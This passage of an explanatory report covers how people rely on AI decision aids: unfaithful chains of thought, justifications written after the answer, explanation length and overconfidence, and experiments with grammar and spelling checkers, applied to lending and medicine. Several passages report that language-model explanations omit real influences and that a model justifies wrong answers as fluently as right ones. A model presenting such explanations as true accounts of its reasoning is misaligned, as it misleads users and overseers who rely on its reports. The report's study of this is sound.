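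| High | Ample | Easy | The user's own answer, then the recommendation with evidence she can check |
| High | Ample | Hard | Evidence for and against the user's own hypotheses, and a colleague's opinion |

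## Using explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences instead of weights or a heat map, and the designer can choose how long the explanation is and when it appears. The loan officer reads that the applicant's repayments already take half of his income and that another loan would leave him little to live on. A colleague might say the same, so she can follow the explanation without learning a new way to reason. But the model may have produced its recommendation in a quite different way that the explanation doesn't describe.

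### Three texts that look alike

The paragraph on her screen may be the model's *chain of thought*, the text a language model produces before its final answer. The model generates text in small pieces, each depending on the ones before it, so the chain influences the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain's practical purpose as giving the model extra room for computation, which helps it answer more accurately.

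The paragraph may also be a summary of the model's chain of thought. Lack and colleagues note that products may hide the full text and show a version shortened by a smaller model, or show only labels such as "analysing" or "evaluating".

An explanation may also be a *justification written afterwards*, where the model is given a finished answer and asked to defend it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) took a right and a wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions and asked ChatGPT why each answer was correct. It produced reasons for both. Participants in their experiment rated how well these texts justified the answers. When the texts had no links to sources, the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

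| Text | What a bank could use it for | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Looking for signs of a fault, such as a mention of the postcode | Influences that never appear in the text |
| Summary | Following the main steps quickly | Doubts and contradictions in the full chain |
| Justification written afterwards | Finding claims to check against the documents | How the model reached its answer |

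Users easily confuse the three. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and nine of them thought its responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Some thought so because the responses cited sources, and others because the responses were laid out step by step. Three participants, all knowledgeable about language models, firmly disagreed.

### Whether the text describes the process

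A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than a justification written after the answer, because it influences the answer. But it can still omit other influences, such as an applicant's postcode.

Researchers can test a chain of reasoning by altering it. If they change "half of his income" to "a tenth of his income" and the model still recommends declining the loan, the repayments probably mattered less than the text suggested. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research that used such alterations, and other research that measured whether a model's written explanation supports the model's output. In the latter research, a large share of explanations did not.

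Lack and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), in which chains of thought did not always represent the process behind the answer. Some chains may be faithful to that process, but someone reading a single chain can't tell whether it is one of them. Kim and colleagues add that even a model's developers find faithfulness extremely difficult to judge, especially without access to the model's internal workings. Tests of faithfulness may also be unreliable, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for evaluating them.

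Given this evidence, the bank has a reason to investigate if the chain of thought mentions the postcode, but the bank can't rule out that the postcode mattered just because the chain omits it.

### Longer explanations and confidence

Fluent text can also affect how confident people feel about an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For each question, the 301 participants saw a model's answer and its written explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the probability that the model assigned to the answer.

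The researchers compared how well the participants and the model could tell right answers from wrong ones. They also compared *calibration*, which is how well stated confidence matches accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions and a reader gives every answer a 70% chance of being right. She is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If longer explanations raise her estimate to 85% for every answer, she becomes overconfident and still can't tell which 30 answers are wrong.

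Participants in the experiments similarly overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. According to Koch's (2026) review of research on AI and self-assessment, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, longer explanations also did not help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The questions were hard for lay people, who could seldom check an explanation against their own knowledge.

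Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, with hesitant wording for doubtful answers, participants' confidence became better calibrated and they got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The model's probabilities therefore contained useful information that its usual wording did not convey.

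Written explanations don't always make people more confident. In the fact-checking experiment reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who read explanations were less confident than people who read retrieved passages, whether their judgements were right or wrong. But when the explanation readers were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

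### Reasoning with a missing step

Park and colleagues tested whether people notice mistakes in a chain of thought. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture and description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and a chain of thought. Some chains were sound, while in others the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

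Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Chain of reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

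Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. The figure of 39.4% probably overstates how many people found them, because 15.5% reported an error in a sound chain. Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but to notice a gap they have to know what the complete argument would contain. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the unaltered chains that the researchers examined from six models.

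Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82). Participants who missed an error reported almost as much trust as those who had read a sound chain (3.12 against 3.23), while those who noticed one reported much less (1.99). Noticing an error could itself lower both ratings, and participants gave the two ratings one after the other on the same scale, which may have strengthened the correlation. Park and colleagues don't claim that agreeing with a verdict makes people trust the system and stop checking. Average trust was below the midpoint of 4 even for sound chains, so few of these readers can have trusted the system blindly.

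The researchers also varied the tone of the chains. Tone hardly affected trust, but 50.4% of participants reported an error when the wording was hedged with words such as "might" and "possibly", compared with 40.5% when it was confident. These percentages appear to include chains without errors, so a confident tone may have discouraged false alarms as well as correct reports.

### The case for leaving reasons out

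Lack and colleagues think that developers should be discouraged from having models give users reasons at all, and that AI training courses should warn against it. They would keep chains of thought as an internal tool for improving and moderating a model's answers.

Lack and colleagues argue that a chain of thought that reads "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering the evidence" resembles a person deliberating, so readers come to see the model as something that could make a judgement. This alone doesn't make readers defer to it. A nurse wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate a dose, even though most people can reason. Readers defer when they also believe that the model knows better than they do, and Lack and colleagues think computers' reputation for precision encourages this belief.

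Readers may then extend their trust too far. A loan officer who has seen a model summarise payslips well may assume that it can also judge borrowers, although the two tasks require different abilities. Lack and colleagues call this mistake the fallacy of composition.

Lack and colleagues want evidence of performance to replace reasons. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because clinical studies have shown that the drugs help particular patients. Similarly, a hospital could adopt an AI because studies show that it improves outcomes. Lack and colleagues also argue that a faithful chain of thought would not solve the problem, because an accurate account of how a model reached a wrong answer doesn't ensure that the user will reject that answer.

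The warning against treating fluent text as proof of understanding is sound, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. Lack and colleagues report no experiment of their own and acknowledge that chains of thought don't necessarily increase deference. Much of the clinical research they cite tested other kinds of explanation, but Xu and colleagues' experiments on skin diagnosis included explanations written by language models. Lay participants became more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. These results are a stronger reason to withhold such explanations from the public than from specialists.

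EU law also entitles many loan applicants to an explanation, so a bank can't stop giving reasons altogether. Its staff could write the explanation from facts they have checked. But a general rule against explanations written by language models would also prevent the benefit seen in the experiment with law-school questions, where ChatGPT's explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones.

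### Sources and visible contradictions

The main experiment by Kim and colleagues, published before Lack and colleagues' paper, suggests that it matters what accompanies an explanation. Its 308 participants each answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an AI called Theta that was right half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

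The first two columns of figures in the table show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two show their accuracy in the experiment and what it would be with an AI that was right 90% of the time, if they behaved the same way.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Accuracy, AI right 50% | Accuracy, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
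| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with an answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Participants who saw sources without explanations still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers was high to begin with because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test.

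Showing sources alone gave the best accuracy in the experiment. By the same calculation, showing both sources and explanations would give higher accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. A designer who wants the highest average accuracy could therefore choose a different display from one who wants to limit overreliance.

Most participants gained little from the content of the sources, because 189 of the 308 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of this difference may be because participants chose whether to click, and more careful people may have been more likely to do so.

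Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model wrote that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three texts, so other differences between the questions may explain the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to have a second model remove contradictions when summarizing an explanation.

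### Evidence on the same screen

People are more likely to open evidence when it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. Half the verdicts were right. Participants could use the verdict or decide the claim needed more research, and they could open two evidence documents without leaving the page.

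One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and the third saw only the verdict and a certainty figure.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Explanations made no significant difference to reliance, but people who received them opened less of the evidence. That would save time if the explanation reflected the documents reliably, but people could miss a document that contradicted the verdict if the explanation left it out. Every group had access to evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself reduced overreliance.

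Explanations of a model's certainty also show that fluent text can still contain unfamiliar reasoning. Warren and colleagues identified pairs of phrases that had affected the model's certainty, then had the model describe them. For a claim about windmills, one reason for doubt was that "expended to" in a document resembled "invested in building" in the claim. Few people would consider that a reason for doubt, and some participants found these explanations confusing. Explanations that follow the model's process more closely may expose unfamiliar reasoning that ordinary prose hides.

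In this experiment, participants who used explanations more reported more trust, while those who used evidence more reported less. Both correlations were weak (0.26 and −0.29), and they do not show that explanations increase trust or that evidence reduces it. One participant described the reverse, saying that distrust led them to check the evidence. The correlation between trust and following the AI was positive across all participants but negative within each of the three groups. Because the groups barely differed in trust or reliance, one of these results may have the wrong sign.

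### What a designer can do

**Sources.** A designer can link each factual claim to a source that opens on the same screen. If the loan officer clicks on "repayments take half of his income", she should see the relevant lines of the bank statement and payslip. If no document supports a claim, the software should mark it as unsupported or leave it out. Someone also has to check that the sources match the claims. Kim and colleagues cite research in which popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources.

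**Uncertainty.** In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the certainty figure was unrelated to whether the verdict was right, but participants still used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. A bank should therefore check the figures against known outcomes before showing them. It can then make the wording as confident as the figures justify, as Steyvers and colleagues did, instead of using the model's default wording.

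**Missing steps.** Asking a second model to look for gaps only partly solves the problem. With one set of instructions, the six models that Park and colleagues tested found between 30% and 68% of the missing steps. Instructions that focused on omissions raised detection to 90% in a further test, but also produced false alarms on half of the sound chains of reasoning. For loans, a fixed list may work better. The screen could show the loan officer every item that the bank's policy requires and mark any that the explanation doesn't cover, such as the applicant's savings.

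A justification needs a plain label, such as "Written after the recommendation to help you check it. This is not a record of how the model reached it." The software should also avoid phrases such as "I considered" and animations that suggest the model is thinking. None of these experiments tested such a label, and officers may soon stop noticing it. After a few weeks of use, the bank could ask officers what they can learn from the justification about how the model works. If many answer that it shows how the model decided, the label has failed.

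## What grammar and spelling checkers show

Most people who write on a computer already use a simple decision aid, the spelling or grammar checker. It underlines words in colour, often suggests a replacement, and leaves the writer to accept or ignore it. Each mark, or flag, is a recommendation, and a one-page letter can easily contain a dozen.

Checkers are convenient for studying reliance because many errors have a known correction. An experimenter can put "there" for "their" in a text and count how many people fix it. Checkers usually explain a flag by citing a grammar rule, but fluent writers follow many rules they can't state. Someone who would never write "a wooden old lovely table" may not know that English has a usual order for adjectives. She judges by ear, so a checker that cites the rule gives her an unfamiliar kind of reason.

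A checker also gives a kind of advice when it flags nothing, because writers may take an unmarked sentence to be correct.

| What the checker does | What the writer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a real error | Leaves it | Underreliance |
| Flags correct text (a false alarm) | Changes it | Overreliance |
| Misses a real error | Leaves it | Overreliance, if she would have found it alone |

Because of the condition in the last row, experimenters need a comparison group that works without the checker.

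### Students editing a business letter

Galletta and colleagues (2005) asked 65 students at a US university to edit a business letter in Word 2003, with the checker on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five correct passages that it flagged by mistake, and five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out".

The researchers used the median score on standardised admission tests to divide the students into stronger and weaker writers. They expected the weaker writers to benefit most from correct flags but also to accept false alarms, and the stronger writers to know when to overrule the checker.

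| | Weaker writers with the checker on | Stronger writers with the checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Errors it flagged | Improved to the level of stronger writers | Improved, but by less |
| Correct text it flagged | Did much worse | Did much worse |
| Errors it missed | Did somewhat worse | Left about twice as many |

Word's correct flags helped as intended. Its false alarms misled both stronger and weaker writers, and verbal ability gave no detectable protection. On the errors that Word missed, the stronger writers did best of all without the checker, but with it they did no better than the weaker writers.

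Galletta and colleagues thought that the stronger writers had become lazy and stopped looking for errors. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton offer another explanation in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (2021). A strong writer may hesitate over a difficult word, see no flag and decide the word must be right. A weak writer wouldn't have noticed the word anyway, so the missing flag can't make her do worse.

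On this account, the strong writer may be reasoning quite sensibly. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a word is wrong, and she believes the checker catches 80% of such errors and never flags a correct word. If the checker doesn't flag this one, the chance that it is wrong falls to:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = about 17%

In that case, it is reasonable to leave the word alone. But Word missed half of the errors in the letter, and at a 50% detection rate the chance of an error would be 33%. Her mistake would be overestimating the checker rather than inattention.

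The two explanations suggest different remedies. A lazy writer might need to read the text before turning the checker on, while a writer who uses it to settle doubts needs to know how often it misses this kind of error. Gadala and colleagues cite a study of breast X-rays by Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) that fits their account better. Software that marked suspicious areas mostly helped less able readers find the easier cancers. It made the more able readers, but not the less able ones, miss more of the difficult cancers.

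### How the mix of errors changes the result

The letter experiment compared having the checker on with having it off, so it tested flags rather than explanations. A good explanation beside a false alarm might have stopped some students from spoiling correct text. But explanations could hardly have helped with the errors the checker missed, because it can only explain what it flags. Better explanations therefore would not prevent the harm specific to the stronger writers, which came from those missed errors.

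The experiment used equal numbers of correct flags, false alarms and missed errors, which made the three effects easy to compare, but few real documents have such a mix. The next table gives invented rates that roughly follow the pattern in the experiment.

| Chance of an error in the finished text | Stronger writer, checker off → on | Weaker writer, checker off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Each error that the checker flags | 20% → 5% | 50% → 5% |
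| Each correct passage that it flags | 5% → 45% | 5% → 45% |
| Each error that it misses | 30% → 60% | 55% → 60% |

Multiplying these rates by the number of items of each kind gives the expected number of errors in three documents. The second column lists correct flags, false alarms and missed errors, in that order.

| Document | Items | Stronger writer, off → on | Weaker writer, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
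| The experiment's letter | 5, 5, 5 | 2.75 → 5.50 | 5.50 → 5.50 |
| Rough draft | 30, 2, 4 | 7.30 → 4.80 | 17.30 → 4.80 |
| Polished draft | 3, 6, 3 | 1.80 → 4.65 | 3.45 → 4.65 |

Used in the same way, the checker doubles the stronger writer's errors in the letter and cuts them by a third in the rough draft. For her, one false alarm cancels the benefit of almost three correct flags (0.40 / 0.15), and one missed error cancels the benefit of two (0.30 / 0.15). She is better off running the checker on a rough draft and proofreading the polished one without it.

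The calculation assumes that false flags don't change how people react to later flags. But a writer who has just dismissed five bad suggestions may ignore the sixth, even if it is right.

The mix also depends on the software. In one test of 20 common grammar errors, Word 2003 found only six and suggested the wrong correction for two of those. Newer checkers may well find more. Ranalli and Yamashita (2022) note in *Automated written corrective feedback* that machine-learning tools such as Grammarly could correct more of the errors common among second-language writers than simpler checkers can. Grammarly also comments on style and tone, where there is often no right or wrong answer, so a count of remaining errors would not cover all of its advice.

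### Flagging more or flagging less

A grammar or spelling checker estimates how likely a word is to be wrong and flags it if the estimate passes a threshold, which the designer can change. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms.

Gadala and colleagues tested whether one threshold suits everyone. They gave 47 people, mostly students, four passages averaging 650 words, two easy and two difficult. A simulated checker marked words in red without suggesting corrections. Each person edited one easy and one difficult passage with a sensitive setting, which missed fewer errors, and the other two with a more specific setting, which flagged fewer correct words. The researchers told participants that the checker could both miss errors and flag correct words.

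| Passage | Setting | Errors flagged | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Sensitive | 13 | 0 | 9 |
| Easy | Specific | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Difficult | Sensitive | 17 | 0 | 12 |
| Difficult | Specific | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The two settings make the same total number of mistakes on each kind of passage, so a buyer comparing them by accuracy alone would see no difference.

On average, the setting made little difference for the participants either. They left 6.79 errors in easy passages with the sensitive setting and 7.47 with the specific one. But the effect differed between better and weaker editors. On easy passages, the better half left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker half did better with the specific one. On difficult passages, the weaker half did better with the sensitive setting, and the better half did about equally well with both. Gadala and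 colleagues suggest that some words were so hard that even good editors couldn't decide about them, whether or not they were flagged.

The evidence for these findings is uneven. The researchers ran eight tests of whether the better setting depended on the person's ability, using two measures of ability, two ways of counting errors and two levels of difficulty. Only one was significant (p = 0.040). It measured ability by how many errors people left in the four passages, and those errors were also the outcome. There is better evidence that the effect of ability on the choice of setting also changed with difficulty, since three of the four tests for this were significant. The experiment had no group without a checker, so it can't show whether either setting was better than no checker.

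Participants also took a separate 30-word dictation as another measure of ability. Those who spelled better in it corrected many more of the misspellings in the passages, but they wrongly changed about as many correct words as poorer spellers did (7.3 against 7.6 across the four passages). In the letter experiment, too, skill with language gave little protection against false alarms. Spelling well seems to be a different ability from doubting a checker when it flags a correct word.

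Letting people choose their own setting may not help. Of the 47 participants, 35 preferred one of the two checkers, but they were no more likely to prefer the one they had made fewer errors with than the other. Better spellers were no better at choosing. Gadala and colleagues point out that some alerting software already has adjustable settings (one breast-cancer tool has nine combinations), often without guidance on how to choose. They recommend testing the actual tool with typical users and cases.

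### Regular users without their checker

Writers may also lose skill by relying on a checker. Wei and Nishimoto (2026), in *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for such a loss in 88 native English speakers. Participants listened to 50 sentences and typed the missing word in each, without a spelling checker. The screen then underlined their mistakes, and they could click on any mistake to see the correct spelling. Afterwards they retook the test and answered a questionnaire, in which about half said they used spelling checkers in their daily work or studies.

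Wei and Nishimoto also calculated the share of original mistakes that each person had looked at and then corrected in the second test. They call this share "true awareness" and split participants at the median, 0.52. The table shows the average number of mistakes in the second test.

| | Uses a checker | Doesn't use one |
|---|---|---|
| High awareness | 1.70 | 1.04 |
| Low awareness | 7.74 | 3.00 |

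Wei and Nishimoto conclude that checkers have little effect on people with high awareness and worsen spelling among people with low awareness. Their data can't support this causal claim, because they did not assign anyone to use a checker and poor spellers have an obvious reason to use one. Mistakes in the first test alone accounted for 66% of the variation in the second, yet the comparison in the table doesn't adjust for them. The users with low awareness may have been the worst spellers from the start.

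The large gap between the rows is partly a result of how the researchers divided people by awareness. Someone who makes ten mistakes and corrects nine goes into the high group with perhaps one mistake left, while someone who corrects only one goes into the low group with nine. The claim that checkers affect the two groups differently depends on a statistical interaction with p = 0.050, at the usual threshold for significance.

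To find out whether checkers make people worse at spelling, researchers could randomly assign people to write with or without one for several months and then test everyone without it. The test should use new words, since participants in this experiment may have remembered the spellings they had just seen.

On average, participants opened the correct spelling for only 58% of their mistakes, even though the mistakes were already underlined and the spelling was one click away. This result is useful for designers who plan to show explanations only on request. Participants' own reports of how often they made spelling mistakes in daily life barely improved the prediction of their second score.

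### When explanations reduced overreliance

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 264 participants looked for the shortest path with AI suggestions, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar with them. The researchers focused on partial explanations, a form of cognitive forcing that gives some of the reasoning and leaves the user to work out the rest.

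Partial explanations reduced overreliance, and full explanations reduced it more. If explanations helped mainly by forcing people to work things out, partial ones should have helped more than full ones. It seems more likely that the reasons themselves were useful, and that people did better when they had all of them.

Most experiments have found no such benefit. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task (*The effects of explanations on automation bias*). The explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it, although participants finished sooner with them.

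The most likely reason for the difference is that users could check the answers. A fluent speaker who reads a grammar checker's reason for a change can judge whether it applies to her sentence. A user given a route can follow it and compare it with any shortcut she notices, though she can't tell from the route alone that it is the shortest. Lay users have no similar way to check a marked area on a scan.

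Vasconcelos and colleagues explain several earlier results this way. They suggest that Bansal's participants could judge the mood of a review too easily to need an explanation, and that the explanations for the harder law-school questions were too complicated to save any effort. But explanations did help people detect errors in an experiment on open-ended questions, where finding an answer alone would have taken more work. Vasconcelos and colleagues, like Fok and Weld, were interpreting results they already knew. A stronger test would be to measure how long people need to solve each problem and to check each explanation, and then predict where the explanations will help.

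The benefit also seems to depend on the user. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026), a short workshop paper by one of the researchers behind the 2025 experiments, reports that participants engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that highlighting words in biographies helped only when readers could already see the answer fairly clearly. A native speaker who gets a grammar suggestion is often in that position, but someone who has studied English for two years is less likely to be.

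De Jong also doubts that such effects will last, since most experiments test them in a single session. At work, people see the same prompts repeatedly and may learn to answer them without thinking, as they do with security warnings. He worries that people who reflect only when software prompts them may not develop a habit of checking their own work that they can rely on when the software is gone.

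### Three explanations of one sentence

Galletta and colleagues give an example of a false alarm that shows how much the content of an explanation can matter. A researcher writes "Multiple regression was run", referring to a single statistical method that uses several factors to predict an outcome. Microsoft Word underlines "regression" and suggests "regressions". If she accepts, Word underlines "was" and suggests "were". The resulting sentence, "Multiple regressions were run", is grammatical but means something else.

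A checker could explain the first suggestion in at least three ways. The wording in this table is invented.

| Explanation | What the writer reads | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule name | "Noun number error" | Recall the rule and decide whether it applies |
| Example | "Multiple test was run" → "Multiple tests were run" | Decide whether her sentence is of the same kind |
| Meaning | "This change assumes you ran several separate regressions." | Compare the assumption with what she did |

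The rule name is short, but she can learn from it only what kind of mistake the software has flagged. It may even make the false alarm more convincing, as jargon did for circular explanations of science. The example is easier to follow but misleading, because her sentence looks just like the faulty one. To recognize the false alarm, she would have to notice that "multiple regression" is a fixed term and "multiple test" is not.

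The explanation by meaning states the mistaken assumption. The researcher knows how many regressions she ran, so she can reject the suggestion without knowing any grammatical terms. An assistant editing her report who has never studied statistics would get much less from the explanation, because he might not know whether she ran one regression or five and would have to ask her.

When a suggestion changes the meaning of a sentence, there is a good case for explaining that change first. Other corrections, such as changing "go" to "goes" in "She go to work by train", leave the meaning as it was, so the checker has to cite a rule or give an example.

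A comparison of the three explanation formats has to include false alarms, because the differences appear when the checker is wrong. With a real error such as "Multiple test was run", the rule, the example and the meaning all support the right correction, so all three formats would seem fine to a designer who tried them only on real errors.

### Writers working in a second language

Unlike many native speakers, people who learned English in a classroom often know grammar rules better than they can hear mistakes. They may know what "subject-verb agreement" means and be able to recite the rule, but they can't always hear that a sentence is wrong. The name of a rule can therefore be a familiar reason for them, even if it means nothing to many native speakers.

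Knowing a rule doesn't help much with choices of wording. Yewon Kim and colleagues studied non-native English writers choosing between paraphrases suggested by an AI, with several kinds of help available. The aid they used most was a translation into their first language. A writer who can't feel the difference between two English sentences may notice it immediately in Korean or Spanish, where she has a native speaker's intuition.

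How often people use an aid doesn't show how well they choose with it. A translation gives the writer the rough meaning of an English sentence but may lose its tone. If an English request is too blunt for a letter to a professor, a polite translation could hide the fault the writer was trying to find. To test whether translations help writers choose better sentences, fluent judges would need to compare the sentences writers choose with and without them.

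Learners also want to need less help next time. Wei and Nishimoto cite research in which AI grammar tools made people's texts more correct without a corresponding improvement in their understanding of the rules. This is unsurprising when users can fix a sentence with one click. How people use feedback may matter as much as what it contains. De Jong mentions Riedl and Bogert's study of chess players, in which the way players chose to engage with an AI's feedback determined whether they improved or stagnated.

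A teacher who wants students to learn could set the checker to mark an error but not show the correction until they have tried to fix it themselves. Someone sending an urgent email would find this irritating, and has good reason to want the corrected sentence straight away.

### Generating and judging grammar explanations

To explain errors automatically, developers need to decide what an explanation should contain. EXPECT, a dataset from 2023, labels a correction with *evidence words*, which are the words in the sentence that show why the correction is needed, and an *error type*, which names the kind of mistake. In "She go to work by train", the evidence word would be "She" and the error type would be subject-verb agreement.

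Evidence words show the writer where to look. For the false alarm about regression, the evidence word would presumably be "multiple", the word the checker misinterpreted. But even with that word highlighted, she would still have to work out that the checker had treated it as meaning "several".

A language model can write the explanation as a sentence instead. *GEE* (2023), a project on explaining grammatical errors, tested this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Given one worked example, GPT-4 produced explanations for only 60.2% of the errors. The researchers next had their system list each separate change between the faulty and the corrected text before GPT-4 explained each one. Human judges rated 93.9% of these explanations as correct for German and 98.0% for Chinese.

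Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so the first figure doesn't show what a current model can do unaided. The gain from listing the changes still suggests that GPT-4's difficulty lay partly in keeping track of the edits. Even with the changes listed, a German learner with 20 corrections on a page would on average read about one incorrect explanation (20 × 0.061 = 1.2). As in the experiment with architectural styles, a false explanation of a valid correction could leave her with a false belief.

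A correct explanation may also fail to help. "The verb must agree with its subject" is true of "She go to work by train" but useless to someone who doesn't know which word is the subject. These ratings concern only explanations of genuine errors. In use, a checker will explain its false alarms too, and those explanations can accurately state a real rule that doesn't apply. In the regression example, the statement that "multiple" takes a plural noun is correct, but it supports a bad change.

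Testing whether explanations are useful would require observing what writers do. Researchers could show some people a correction alone and others the same correction with an explanation, include a realistic share of wrong corrections, and record which ones people accept. A week later, they could test the same people on new sentences with the same kinds of error to see whether they had learned the rules. The second test is needed because people who accepted every correction would do well on the first if the checker was good, even if they had learned nothing.

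### What carries over to medicine and lending

The finding about missed errors has a close parallel in medicine. Gadala and colleagues note that more able readers of breast X-rays, like the stronger writers, became more likely to miss what the software missed, while less able readers were less affected. They also cite Zheng and colleagues (2001), who found that a higher rate of false prompts made readers miss more signs of possible cancer in areas the software had not marked. A hospital that measures only how doctors respond to the software's prompts would overlook both effects.

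A loan officer usually gets a recommendation on every application, but the software may give her no information about parts of it. If it flags suspicious payslips, she may stop reading the others carefully, and explaining the flags won't prompt her to check a forged payslip that the software didn't flag.

The actual rates don't carry over to cancer screening, and neither does the way the invented example added up errors. A misplaced comma does almost no harm, but a missed cancer may be fatal and a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital has to weight these outcomes before it chooses a threshold. Cancer is also rare among people who attend screening, so most of the marks a sensitive tool makes will be false alarms.

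A writer knows what she meant, so she can say with authority whether a suggested correction changes her meaning. Doctors and loan officers lack this advantage, since nobody can say with the same authority whether an applicant will repay. The encouraging result with spelling and grammar therefore applies more safely to the facts on a loan officer's screen than to the forecast of repayment. The students who edited the business letter were somewhat closer to the loan officer's position, because they were correcting someone else's text.

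A bank could still borrow the method by planting errors in the documents of old applications, some that its software flags and some that it misses, and adding correct entries that the software flags by mistake. Half the officers would work with the flags on and half with them off. The bank should mix these three kinds of entry in the proportions that its software produces, since equal numbers could make a useful tool look harmful or a harmful one look useful.
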